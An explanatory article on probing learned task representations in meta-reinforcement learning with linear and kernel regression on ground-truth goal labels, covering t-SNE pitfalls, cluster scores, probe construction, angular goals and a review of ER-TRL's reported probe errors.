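# Probing learned task representations with regression on ground-truth goal labels: what the method shows and its limits

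## What is a task representation, and why try to predict the goal from it?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. An agent trained this way usually learns a single task. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one after a little experience. To adapt, the agent has to work out which task it faces, and many systems do this by compressing recent experience into a short vector called a task representation, or task embedding.

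A common way to test whether the vector contains the information that distinguishes the current task from others is to fit a simple regression model that predicts the task's true goal from the vector. The test then measures the prediction error.

### A task with one hidden number

The standard example is a simulated two-legged cheetah that moves in a plane. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) has it run at a target speed v*, drawn at random between 0 and 2 for each task. The reward at each step is −|v − v*|, the negative of the gap between actual and target speed. Only v* changes between tasks, while the cheetah's body and possible actions stay the same. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the usual arrangement, in which tasks share their states and actions and differ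 in the reward, the dynamics or the starting state. In other families of tasks, the hidden parameter is a direction, the location of a target or the mass of the robot's limbs.

The agent never receives v*, but *Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-Based Task Sampling* (2022) notes that it can infer v* from changes in the reward. Suppose the cheetah runs at 1.0 and gets a reward of −0.5. Then v* must be 0.5 or 1.5. If it speeds up to 1.2 and gets −0.3, v* must be 0.9 or 1.5, and only 1.5 fits both observations.

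Formally, this is a partially observed problem in which the hidden part of the state is the task's identity. *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) shows that the best possible policy needs only the current state and a probability distribution over tasks given the experience so far. That distribution can be computed exactly only in the simplest cases, so the agent uses a learned vector instead.

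### From transitions to a vector

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019) introduced PEARL, a method on which many later systems build. PEARL collects transitions from the current task, each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. This collection is the context, c. A neural network called the context encoder maps c to a task representation z, and the policy π(a | s, z) takes z as an input alongside the state. When the task changes, the encoder recomputes z from new transitions, which changes the policy's behavior without changing the network's weights.

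PEARL's encoder computes a bell-shaped distribution over z from each transition and multiplies these together, so the order of the transitions makes no difference. At first, with no experience to go on, the agent draws a z at random and acts on it for a whole episode as a guess about the task. It then adds what happened to the context and draws again. Other designs are simpler. Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, embed each transition separately and take the average. (Usage of "context-based" varies: Beck and colleagues point out that some authors extend it to recurrent agents, whose memory does the encoder's job.)

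Neither of the two best-known ways of training the encoder uses the target speed. PEARL trains it mainly through the critic, a network that takes z as input and predicts future return. *FOCAL* (Li, Yang and Luo, 2020), which learns from fixed logs of past behaviour, trains the encoder to put contexts from the same task close together and contexts from different tasks far apart. The encoder outputs a vector of, say, 5 or 20 numbers, none of which is labelled as the speed.

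The experimenter knows the true parameter v* because they chose it, and this parameter is the goal label. Humplik and colleagues trained part of their agent to predict such labels. The regression test uses the labels only after training has finished, so the agent doesn't learn from them.

### Why return, plots and cluster scores leave a gap

Researchers usually judge a meta-reinforcement learning agent by its return, which depends on both how well the agent infers the task and how well it then acts. A simulated cheetah may infer a target speed of 1.5 perfectly and then stumble. Return can also look passable when the agent infers nothing. If targets are spread evenly between 1 and 2, an agent that always runs at 1.5 loses only 0.25 per step on average. For one class of methods, *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a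 bound on the agent's error that adds the loss from imperfect task inference to other terms that come from the learned model of the environment. Return reflects only the total. Li and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated walking robot, where letting the control objective help train the encoder could raise return even though the task representations were perhaps no better.

So researchers look at the vectors directly, most often with t-SNE, which converts the distances between vectors into neighbour affinities, then places points in two dimensions so that their affinities match the originals as closely as possible. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical example, observes that reward alone does not reflect whether the representation contains information about the task, and uses a t-SNE plot to check. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues drew such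 plots for eight tasks, with 256 samples from each, and concluded that the tasks "cannot be visually distinguished" under one method but can be under their own.

Judging clusters by eye in a t-SNE plot is risky. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that for any dataset with clusters, there are other datasets with arbitrarily weak clusters that give exactly the same t-SNE plots. This is because adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the plot. A large enough constant makes all the points nearly equidistant, yet the plot still shows distinct clusters. t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist, and in one of the paper's examples, adding a single point was enough to destroy the visible clusters. The plots are still informative, since earlier proofs establish that well-separated round clusters do show up in them, and the datasets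 with weakened clusters keep the same ranking of near and far neighbours. But the apparent width of a gap in a t-SNE plot is poor evidence about the width of the gap in the representation.

A few plots do address whether representations are arranged by goal. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) uses principal component analysis, which lacks t-SNE's particular defect, to project cheetah representations onto the two directions in which they vary most, and finds them "visibly ordered" by target speed in five runs. But this is a judgement by eye about two of several dimensions, and it provides no number that another laboratory could compare with its own.

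Cluster separation can also be measured numerically. Li, Huang and Luo (2021) introduced FOCAL++ in *Improved Context-Based Offline Meta-RL with Attention and Contrastive Learning*. They call their method's better clustering "visually evident" from t-SNE, then report the root mean square (RMS) distance between embeddings and the effective separation rate (ESR). ESR, which comes from the original FOCAL paper, is the fraction of pairs of vectors from different tasks that lie further apart than randomly placed vectors would be expected to. For vectors with l coordinates, each between −1 and 1, that threshold is √(2l/3). On a navigation task with sparse rewards, FOCAL++ raised ESR from 0.226 to 0.281 but RMS distance only from 1.283 to 1.288.

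The two scores can also conflict. When Li and colleagues compared four training losses on the cheetah, the one based on squared distance had the highest RMS distance (1.415) and the lowest ESR (0.506). An inverse-square loss had an RMS distance of 1.282 and an ESR of 0.861. This can happen, for example, when half of the tasks are at one corner of the space and half are at the opposite corner. The typical distance is then very large, but about half of the pairs of different tasks coincide, so no policy could tell the tasks in those pairs apart. This collapse lowers ESR but not RMS distance.

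Neither the RMS distance formula nor the ESR formula includes the tasks' goals, which matters more here than the disagreement between the two scores. Suppose eleven tasks have target speeds of 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 2.0, and each task has its own compact cluster. Shuffling the clusters so that the one for 1.4 sits next to the one for 1.9 would leave both scores exactly the same. They measure whether tasks are separated, so testing whether the representation is arranged by goal requires a score that uses the goals.

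### Regression on the goal label

The method for this, known as probing, came from research on images and language. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to work in 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from their vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name "probes" for the small models that make the predictions. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of image-classification networks and kept these classifiers from influencing the networks. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed.

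No layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it, so Alain and Bengio explain that result by separating the amount of information from how easy it is to use. A photograph of a lion and a printout of the file's bytes contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, the cheetah's context holds at least as much information about v* as any vector computed from it. A probe on z measures how easily a model of a given kind can recover the goal, so any report of the result should name the kind of probe.

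Alain and Bengio mostly predicted the classes that their networks had learned to recognise, but they noted that the same method could probe for any other factor. A target speed is a number, so the probe for it is a regression model instead of a classifier. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues fitted what they call simple regression models to predict the true goal label in eight simulated environments. One model was linear, and the other used a kernel, which lets it fit curved relations. They trained their cheetah on target speeds between 1 and 2, the in-distribution tasks, and tested it on both these and out-of-distribution speeds from 0.5 to 1 and from 2 to 2.5.

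The representation is frozen, meaning the encoder's weights do not change while the probe is trained. The experimenter collects many pairs of a vector z and its goal label y, trains the probe on some of them, and then tests it on the rest. The test pairs are kept separate because a flexible enough probe can memorise its training pairs, which would make its error on them meaningless.

Two scores are in common use. Write yᵢ for the true label of test example i, ŷᵢ for the probe's prediction, ȳ for the mean label and n for the number of examples. The root mean squared error is

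RMSE = √[ (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

and the coefficient of determination is

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Suppose the test data consist of three examples with true target speeds 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and the probe predicts 1.1, 1.5 and 1.8. The errors are 0.1, 0 and 0.2 in size. Their squares add up to 0.05, so the mean squared error is about 0.0167, and its square root, the RMSE, is about 0.13. RMSE is in the units of the label, so the probe is typically off by about 0.13 units of speed. R² compares the probe's squared error with that of a constant prediction, which ignores the vector and is always the mean, 1.5. The constant prediction's squared errors add up to 0.5, so R² is 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.9. The RMSE of the constant prediction, about 0.41, is the constant baseline, and it can't be worked out from the probe's RMSE alone. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement on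 the constant prediction, and a negative value means the probe did worse than the constant prediction.

### What a low error might mean

When the error is low, authors tend to draw conclusions of quite different strength, often within one paragraph. For example, Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues present their RMSE figures as a comparison of the quality of task representations and conclude that their training objective "captures the underlying tasks more accurately".

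The modest conclusion is that the goal is decodable, meaning that a specified kind of probe can predict v* from z on data like the test data. The procedure supports this conclusion if the comparison and the data split are sound.

A stronger conclusion is that the agent uses the goal information. If it does, changing z to represent a speed of 1.8 instead of 1.5 should make the cheetah run at about 1.8. This is plausible because the policy receives z as an input. But the policy could respond to some other feature of z and ignore the one the probe found. The regression can't rule this out, because it is fitted to stored vectors without running the policy. Belinkov lists this reliance on correlation among the main weaknesses of probing.

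The strongest conclusion, and by far the vaguest, is that the agent understands its task. At a minimum, this seems to require that the goal can still be decoded, and that the agent still uses it, under conditions that training did not cover, such as target speeds outside the training range or experience gathered by a different policy. Even that may not be enough. Anyone can read a thermostat's target temperature off its dial, and turning the dial changes the heating, but few people would say that a thermostat understands its task.

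## How is a goal-regression probe built, and what do its linear and kernel versions test?

Whether a goal can be decoded depends on the probe, and probes differ in more than whether they are linear or kernel-based. Two labs using the same frozen encoder can report different errors because one embedded single transitions and the other whole contexts, or because only one tuned its kernel.

### The procedure

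Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues describe their probe in a few sentences, as most papers do. Written out in full, the procedure has nine steps.

1. Freeze the encoder.
2. Collect contexts from tasks with known goals. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues used ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution test tasks per environment and sampled 1,000 transitions from each.
3. Embed each context and store the resulting vector z.
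4. Attach the goal label y to each vector. All vectors from one task get the same label, so 20,000 vectors from 20 tasks have only 20 distinct labels.
5. Split the pairs into training and test data, usually 80% and 20%. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues divided samples. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, kept whole episodes on one side, because moments close together in time are nearly copies of each other.
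6. Standardise each coordinate of z by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, with both numbers computed from the training data alone. The labels can stay in physical units.
7. Fit the probe to the training data, once for each candidate setting of its hyperparameters (the numbers that the fitting itself does not determine).
8. Tune the probe by choosing the setting that best predicts training examples left out of the fit. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a study of decoding from language models, tries twenty penalties between 10⁻² and 10³ and picks one by leave-one-out error, the error on each training example when the probe is fitted to all the others.
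9. Score the chosen probe once on the test data.

Tuning on the test data would make the reported score the best of twenty attempts. When the test tasks are new to the probe, tuning should also leave out whole tasks. Leave-one-out tuning removes one sample but keeps hundreds of others from the same task, so it favours settings that help the probe recognise familiar tasks.

### Single transitions or whole contexts

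The encoder of Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues averages single-transition vectors, so a probe can be applied to either the individual vectors or their averages. The paper seems to probe the individual vectors, since averaging all 1,000 transitions of a task would leave only one vector, which couldn't be split 80/20. The policy, however, receives the average.

The difference can be large. In the earlier cheetah example, one transition left two possible target speeds, 0.5 and 1.5. If they are equally likely, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 1.0, which is always wrong by 0.5. No encoder can remove that error without a second transition. Averaging also reduces noise, because if single-transition vectors scatter independently around the centre for their task, an average of 100 has a tenth of the scatter. A probe on single transitions will therefore usually understate the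 task information available to the policy, and may understate it more for some encoders than for others.

Probing whole contexts takes more data because it needs many contexts from each task. The training and test contexts should also come from separate pools of transitions, or the same transition will contribute to vectors in both sets.

### Least squares and ridge regression

A linear probe predicts ŷ = w·z + b, where w has one weight per coordinate. Ordinary least squares chooses w and b to minimise the sum of squared training errors. Subtracting the training means from the vectors and labels removes b from the problem. Let Z be the matrix whose n rows are the centred vectors, and y the column of centred labels. The sum ‖y − Zw‖² is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means ZᵀZw = Zᵀy, so

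w = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀy.

If the representation z has a single coordinate, the probe's fitted weight is the covariance of z and the goal label y divided by the variance of z. The probe predicts perfectly when the goal changes at a constant rate along some direction in representation space.

Least squares becomes unstable when coordinates nearly duplicate one another, because huge weights of opposite sign can then cancel on the training data and not on the test data. If there are more coordinates than examples, the probe can usually fit any labels at all. Neither problem is likely with 20 coordinates and thousands of examples, but both are common with language models, whose vectors have thousands of coordinates. Ridge regression deals with them by adding a penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖². Setting the derivative to zero again gives

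w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. For one standardised coordinate and 100 examples, the penalty multiplies the least-squares slope by 100/(100 + λ). A λ of 1 shrinks the slope by 1%, a λ of 100 halves it, and a λ of 10,000 leaves so little that the probe predicts almost the mean for every input. Too large a λ can therefore make a well-encoded goal look absent, and too small a λ brings back the instability.

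Ridge is also the reason to standardise the coordinates. It penalises large weights, and a coordinate with a small numerical range needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the prediction. Least squares without this penalty makes the same predictions however the coordinates are scaled.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) fully specifies its probe as closed-form ridge regression with λ = 10⁻⁴, an intercept and a fixed 20% of the data held out, and uses the same setup for every model compared. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) prefers ridge for measuring predictability and ordinary least squares when the weight vector will be used to push a representation in some direction.

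### Kernel ridge regression

A kernel probe can follow a curve. Its formula comes from rewriting ridge regression. The ridge solution satisfies λw = Zᵀ(y − Zw), so w is a weighted sum of the training vectors, w = Zᵀα, with one number αᵢ for each training example. Substituting this back gives

α = (ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹y  and  f(z) = Σ αᵢ (zᵢ·z).

In this version, called the dual form, the vectors appear only in dot products, which measure how similar two vectors are. Any suitable measure of similarity can take their place. The most common is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel,

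k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training vectors, kernel ridge regression is

α = (K + λI)⁻¹y  and  f(z) = Σ αᵢ k(zᵢ, z).

The probe predicts the goal for a new vector by adding up contributions from the training examples, with the nearest ones counting most. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes the same model as the function f that minimises the squared errors plus λ times a squared norm of f. With the RBF kernel, that norm is large for functions that bend sharply.

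The probe needs only pairwise similarities between inputs. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, used this property to train learners on people's moral ratings of described actions, representing the actions only by a table of their similarities. They also point out that kernel ridge regression and Gaussian process regression share one formula for their predictions (for a Gaussian process, the average prediction), so the two methods give the same RMSE when their settings match.

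The width σ sets how far each training example's influence reaches. If σ is tiny, K is close to the identity matrix, so the probe reproduces its training labels and predicts the mean label everywhere else (assuming centred labels). If σ is huge, all vectors are almost equally similar, and the probe predicts roughly the mean. With a very small λ, however, it behaves much like a linear probe. The penalty λ works as it does in ridge. A small value makes the curve pass through every training label, including noise, and a large one flattens it. Many programs use γ = 1/(2σ²) instead of σ, so a large γ means a narrow kernel.

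A kernel probe with untuned settings can fit noise. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) fixed γ at 1 and λ at 10⁻³ and probed several audio networks for properties of sound. Three of the networks normalise the volume of their input, so loudness is missing from their vectors. On these networks, the linear probe's R² for loudness was between −0.02 and 0, as expected, but the kernel probe's was between −0.50 and −0.29 because it had fitted noise. A penalty tuned on the training data would probably have brought the kernel probe's R² back to about 0.

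Computation time is another constraint. Solving for α takes time proportional to n³, so Martel and colleagues used at most 10,000 training examples for the kernel probe and checked on their largest dataset that 100,000 gave stable results.

### Support vector regression

The kernel probe of Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues is support vector regression (SVR) with an RBF kernel. It makes the same kind of prediction, a weighted sum of similarities plus a constant, but it penalises errors differently. SVR minimises

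½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, |yᵢ − f(zᵢ)| − ε),

where w now stands for the weights in the space that the kernel implies. Errors smaller than ε cost nothing, and larger ones cost in proportion to the excess. The training examples strictly inside this tolerance band get a weight of zero and drop out of the formula. The remaining examples are the support vectors. There is no closed form, so a numerical optimiser finds the solution.

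SVR's penalty grows linearly with the error rather than with its square, so a few outliers affect it less than they affect kernel ridge. C works in the opposite direction to λ, so a large C makes the probe fit the training examples more closely and a small one makes it flatter. The band ε is in the units of the label, which makes it easy to set badly. With target speeds between 1 and 2 and ε = 0.5, a constant prediction of 1.5 has zero loss, so the probe ignores the representation entirely. An ε of 0.1, the default in scikit-learn, is small for a direction in radians but is a tenth of the cheetah's training range. The main text of Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues gives no values for C, ε or the kernel width. It also reports RMSE for SVR, which is not quite the error that SVR minimises.

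### When the goal is an angle

Linear probes can fail on a goal that the representation encodes perfectly. Suppose the goal is a direction θ, distributed uniformly from −π to π, and the representation is z = (cos θ, sin θ). This representation keeps all the information about θ, because each point on the circle corresponds to one direction.

A linear probe for θ has the form a·cos θ + b·sin θ + c. The averages of θ, cos θ and sin θ are all zero, so c = 0. Cosine and sine are uncorrelated over the circle, so each weight can be worked out separately as a covariance divided by a variance. The covariance of θ with cos θ is zero, because positive and negative angles cancel, and so a = 0. For the sine,

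E[θ sin θ] = (1/2π) ∫ θ sin θ dθ = 1  and  E[sin² θ] = 1/2,

with the integral running from −π to π, so b = 2. The best linear predictor is 2 sin θ. The variance of its predictions is 4 × 1/2 = 2 and the variance of θ is π²/3, about 3.29, so

R² = 2 / (π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61.

The RMSE is √(π²/3 − 2), about 1.14 radians or 65°, compared with 104° for the constant baseline. The probe predicts the same angle for 30° and 150° because they have the same sine. Their cosines differ, but no fixed weight on the cosine would improve predictions for both positive and negative angles.

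The remedy is to replace the angle labels with cos θ and sin θ and fit a linear probe to each. Here both probes reach R² = 1, and atan2 converts their predictions back into an angle. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider do this for the angle of a simulated pole and measure the error along the shorter arc of the circle, so that 179° and −179° are 2° apart, not 358°. Changing only the error measure would not fix a probe fitted to raw angles, because for a direction close to 180°, 2 sin θ predicts about 0°, which is wrong by either measure.

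A kernel probe fitted to the raw angle does much better because it can fit curves, but it makes large errors near the seam where π meets −π. Directions of 179° and −179° have almost identical representations, but their labels differ by more than 6 radians. A smooth function can't jump between those labels, so it passes through all the values in between. If the fitted curve is exact except within 10° on either side of the seam, where it runs straight from one end of the scale to the other, the inexact zone covers one eighteenth of the circle. R² is 1 minus that share, or 0.94. The RMSE is about 24°, and all of the error comes from directions in that zone.

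How much this matters depends on how much of the circle the goals cover. In Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues' environment, a simulated ant walks in a set direction. The training directions run from −90° to 90° and the out-of-distribution ones extend to ±135°, so the seam lies outside the range. For a perfect (cos θ, sin θ) code, the same calculation gives a linear R² of 0.99 over the half circle. For directions spread evenly between −135° and 135°, R² is 0.90 and the RMSE is 0.42 radians, so a linear probe could show a sizeable error in radians even on a perfect representation.

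*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular codes for days of the week and months of the year in two language models, though *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the shape of the weekday code.

### What a gap between kernel and linear scores means

If a kernel probe predicts the goal much better than a linear probe does, the natural explanation is that the representation encodes the goal nonlinearly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a case where this is true by construction. They passed the five numbers that describe a cart with a pole on it through a fixed, nonlinear mixing function, which was invertible and so lost no information. Ridge regression then recovered the original numbers poorly, while a small neural network probe still reached an R² of 1.

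Similar gaps appear in trained networks, where nobody knows the encoding in advance. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a network that learns from camera images to predict how scenes will change, including a scene where a robot pushes a block. A linear probe's predictions of the block's angle had a correlation of 0.902 with the true values, and a small neural network probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.990. For the block's location, the correlations were 0.986 and 0.999. The gap is larger for the angle, as the circle example would suggest.

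The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe can change which of two models looks better. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a variant that scores worse than the original on block angle with a linear probe but clearly better with a neural-network probe. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) reports a variant that scores slightly worse than the original on block angle with a linear probe, but not with a nonlinear one. Ranking the models by linear probes alone would have favoured the original both times. It isn't clear that this ranking would be right, since a policy is usually a nonlinear network too and may easily use information that is encoded nonlinearly.

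The choice of label can also create a gap between the linear and kernel probes' scores. Martel and colleagues probed for the average frequency of a sound, first in hertz and then in semitones, a logarithmic scale. For one audio network, the linear probe's R² was 0.67 and the kernel probe's was 0.91 in hertz, but both were 0.89 in semitones, even though the vectors were identical. Martel and colleagues describe frequency in hertz as lying on a curved manifold, but one could equally say that the network encodes frequency almost linearly in semitones. The same issue arises with goal labels when a task multiplies a robot's mass by some factor, because the label can be the factor or its logarithm. The choice hardly matters for the factors Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues used, which range from about 0.54 to 1.84. If a representation encoded the logarithm exactly and the logarithms were evenly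 spread, a linear probe for the factor itself would still reach an R² of about 0.98.

Sometimes the linear probe is badly fitted. On filtered white noise, Martel and colleagues found a linear R² below −1 for frequency in hertz, compared with 0.97 in semitones. Curvature can't easily explain a score that low, because least squares with an intercept never does worse than predicting the mean on its own training data. With 80,000 training examples and 513 parameters, it should do about as well on similar test data. But they fitted the linear probe by gradient descent, in at most about 31,000 steps that each moved a weight by roughly 0.001, so no weight could move much further than 31. The labels ran from about 500 to 5,000 hertz. The three datasets with an R² below −1 were also the three smallest, on which the optimiser took the fewest steps. An unfinished fit seems the likelier cause, and the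 closed-form solution would have avoided it.

Too little training data has similar effects. On the largest dataset in that study, a collection of songs, the linear probe's R² for loudness was 0.34 with 8,400 training examples, 0.72 with 21,000 and 0.89 with 210,000. The kernel probe reached 0.95 with 10,000. An experimenter with about 10,000 examples would have seen a gap of roughly 0.6 and might have inferred a strongly curved code, but the gap with full data was 0.06. Smaller training sets also meant fewer optimiser steps, so the shortage of data may not be the only cause. In other cases a shortage hurts the kernel probe more, because a flexible curve needs more examples than a straight line, and a real gap goes unnoticed. A flexible probe may also score higher by memorising which cluster of vectors goes with which label.

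### Kernel analysis

Older work measured the complexity of the probe itself. In *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011) studied how the representation of an image changes from layer to layer in a trained network. For each layer, they computed the table K of RBF similarities between images and found its principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation in K. They then fitted a linear model to predict the labels from the d leading components and recorded its error e(d). A larger d allows more complicated solutions, so the curve of e(d) shows how simple a model can be and still solve the task. For each d, they used the kernel width that gave the lowest error.

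In the circle example, such a curve depends on which label the probe predicts, even though the representation stays the same. For directions spread evenly over the circle, the leading components after the constant one are sin θ and cos θ, followed by sin 2θ and cos 2θ, and so on. A probe for sin θ needs only the first pair, because sin θ is a simple function of the representation. The angle θ itself is a more complicated function, so its probe has an R² of 0.61 with one pair, 0.76 with two and 0.83 with three, and needs ten pairs to reach 0.94.

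Montavon and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of network, using 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 small photographs. The number of components needed for a given accuracy fell from the first layer to the last. On the photographs, most of this drop came in the last layer of a plain network, but it was spread over several layers of a convolutional network, which applies the same local filters across the whole image. By contrast, *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) fitted probes at four depths in each of two larger image networks and found that intermediate layers tended to outperform the final one.

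Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2013), in *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine*, used kernel analysis to compare networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. They preferred it to test accuracy because accuracy depends on how complex a classifier the training set can support, and because the leading components are reliable even with the few thousand images that an experimenter can show a monkey. They summarised each curve by the area under it. By this measure, the best network matched the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, on moderately varied images and beat it on highly varied ones. The paper's formula computes the error on the same images used to fit the model, so the error must fall as d grows, and only the low-complexity end of the curve is very informative.

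In a follow-up, *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) used kernel ridge regression instead of counting components. They measured complexity as 1/λ and calculated the score as one minus the normalised leave-one-out error. They also reduced each network's features to the number of recording sites and added noise to match the recordings. One network then performed about as well as groups of IT neurons at every level of complexity, whereas simple models of early visual areas scored near zero throughout. A linear classifier tested on held-out images gave a similar ranking.

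Both groups measured how easily a smooth function of the representation can predict the right category, and both said that the result depends on the kernel. Montavon and colleagues note that a task is simple under the RBF kernel when nearby points have the same label, and that this kernel can't efficiently capture regularities such as an object staying the same when it moves across the image. The method also works for regression, so an experimenter could draw the same kind of curve for a goal label by reporting the held-out error at every λ. A table with one linear and one SVR figure per method gives one point from each of two curves, at levels of complexity that the reader can't compare.

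## What did the method show about agents that learn to infer their task?

Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues used goal regression to support a claim about how context encoders should be trained. They designed their method, Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning (ER-TRL), to stop an encoder from learning the behavior of the policy that collected its data. Their paper reports probe errors and returns for the same five methods, so readers can check whether the two agree.

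### Encoders that learn habits

An offline agent learns from fixed logs. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues made their logs by training a separate expert for every task and recording 180,000 transitions from different stages of its training. In Ant-Dir, where a simulated ant must walk in a set direction, the log for a target of 60° therefore contains many transitions in which the ant walks at about 60°, so an encoder can identify the task from the ant's velocity without using the reward.

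This shortcut fails when the agent has to gather its own context. Suppose the target direction is 60° and the agent starts by walking at 0°. The rewards reveal the mistake, but an encoder that relies on velocity outputs the vector for 0°, so the agent keeps walking in the wrong direction.

ER-TRL's remedy is to reduce the mutual information between the task representation z and the policy that collected the data, π_β. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another, and here it can be written as

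I(z; π_β) = H(π_β) − H(π_β | z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The encoder can't affect the first term, so minimising the mutual information means maximising the second, the uncertainty about the logged actions once z is known. The collecting policy is unknown, so a generator network learns to imitate it. The generator produces actions from the state, z and random noise, while a second network tries to tell these actions from the logged ones. If the generated actions are roughly Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, their entropy is ½ log det Σ plus a constant. The encoder then minimises

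L = −½ log det Σ + λ · L_distance,

where L_distance is FOCAL's loss for separating tasks.

The two terms partly conflict. In Ant-Dir, knowing the target direction makes the logged actions easier to predict, because the experts walk in that direction. The entropy term alone would therefore tend to remove the goal from z along with the habits. When Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues dropped the distance loss, returns fell sharply, especially in environments where tasks differ in reward.

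The ER-TRL paper compared its method with four other ways of training the encoder. OfflinePEARL, an offline version of PEARL, trains the encoder only through the critic. The other methods, including ER-TRL, all use the distance loss. FOCAL uses it alone. CSRO adds a different penalty on mutual information, which assumes that z is Gaussian given the logged states and actions. UNICORN adds a decoder that predicts the next state and reward from z. All five methods share a network architecture and an offline learning algorithm, so differences between them should come from how the encoder was trained.

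### The probe and its errors

The eight environments differ in what is hidden. The goal label is a target speed in Cheetah-Vel, a location in Ant-Goal and a direction in Ant-Dir and Humanoid-Dir. In the other four, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker must run as fast as it can, and the label is the factor that scales its mass or friction.

In each environment, Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues used 10 in-distribution and 10 out-of-distribution test tasks, with 1,000 transitions each. They fitted the linear and SVR probes to 16,000 of the resulting vectors and tested them on the other 4,000. The vectors have 20 coordinates, or 40 for the hopper and walker. Each probe's score is a single RMSE over both kinds of task, so we can't tell from it whether the out-of-distribution goals were harder to decode. The vectors used for fitting also included samples from every test task, including the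 out-of-distribution ones.

The linear probe's errors were as follows, with the lowest in each row in bold.

| Environment | OfflinePEARL | FOCAL | CSRO | UNICORN | ER-TRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-Vel | 0.345 | 0.172 | **0.159** | 0.180 | 0.179 |
| Ant-Goal | 0.648 | 0.523 | 0.624 | 0.500 | **0.462** |
| Ant-Dir | 1.628 | 0.614 | 0.490 | 0.531 | **0.455** |
| Humanoid-Dir | 1.360 | 0.866 | 0.988 | 0.876 | **0.854** |
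| Hopper-Mass | 0.349 | 0.322 | 0.264 | 0.238 | **0.227** |
| Hopper-Friction | 0.366 | **0.244** | 0.259 | 0.252 | 0.255 |
| Walker-Mass | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.290 | **0.271** | 0.279 |
| Walker-Friction | 0.370 | 0.372 | 0.364 | 0.368 | **0.353** |

ER-TRL has the lowest error in five of the eight environments. It comes second in Walker-Mass and third in Cheetah-Vel and Hopper-Friction. Some of its leads are small. In Walker-Friction, for example, all five errors are within about 5% of one another, and there is no constant baseline to show whether any of them is good.

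The kernel probe changes some of the comparisons. With it, ER-TRL has the lowest error in Walker-Mass (0.252), while UNICORN has the lowest in Hopper-Friction (0.229 against 0.233) and is slightly ahead in Humanoid-Dir (0.816 against 0.819). In Ant-Dir, FOCAL's error falls from 0.614 to 0.483 radians, while ER-TRL's falls only from 0.455 to 0.442. The gap between them shrinks from 0.160 radians to 0.041, so most of FOCAL's disadvantage came from encoding the direction in a form that a linear probe could not use.

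In Ant-Dir, a linear probe's error is 26° for ER-TRL and 35° for FOCAL. ER-TRL's single-transition vectors seem to be noisy or to lack some of the information about the direction, because a kernel probe has an error of 25° on them and would have almost none on a perfect circular code. The linear error alone wouldn't show this, since a linear probe's error would be about 24° even on a perfect circular code.

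### What the ± probably covers

Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues report probe errors with ± values mostly below 0.01, and they mark many of the lowest errors as statistically significant. In their tables of returns, ± is the standard deviation over five random seeds (five separate training runs), but they do not define it for the probe errors.

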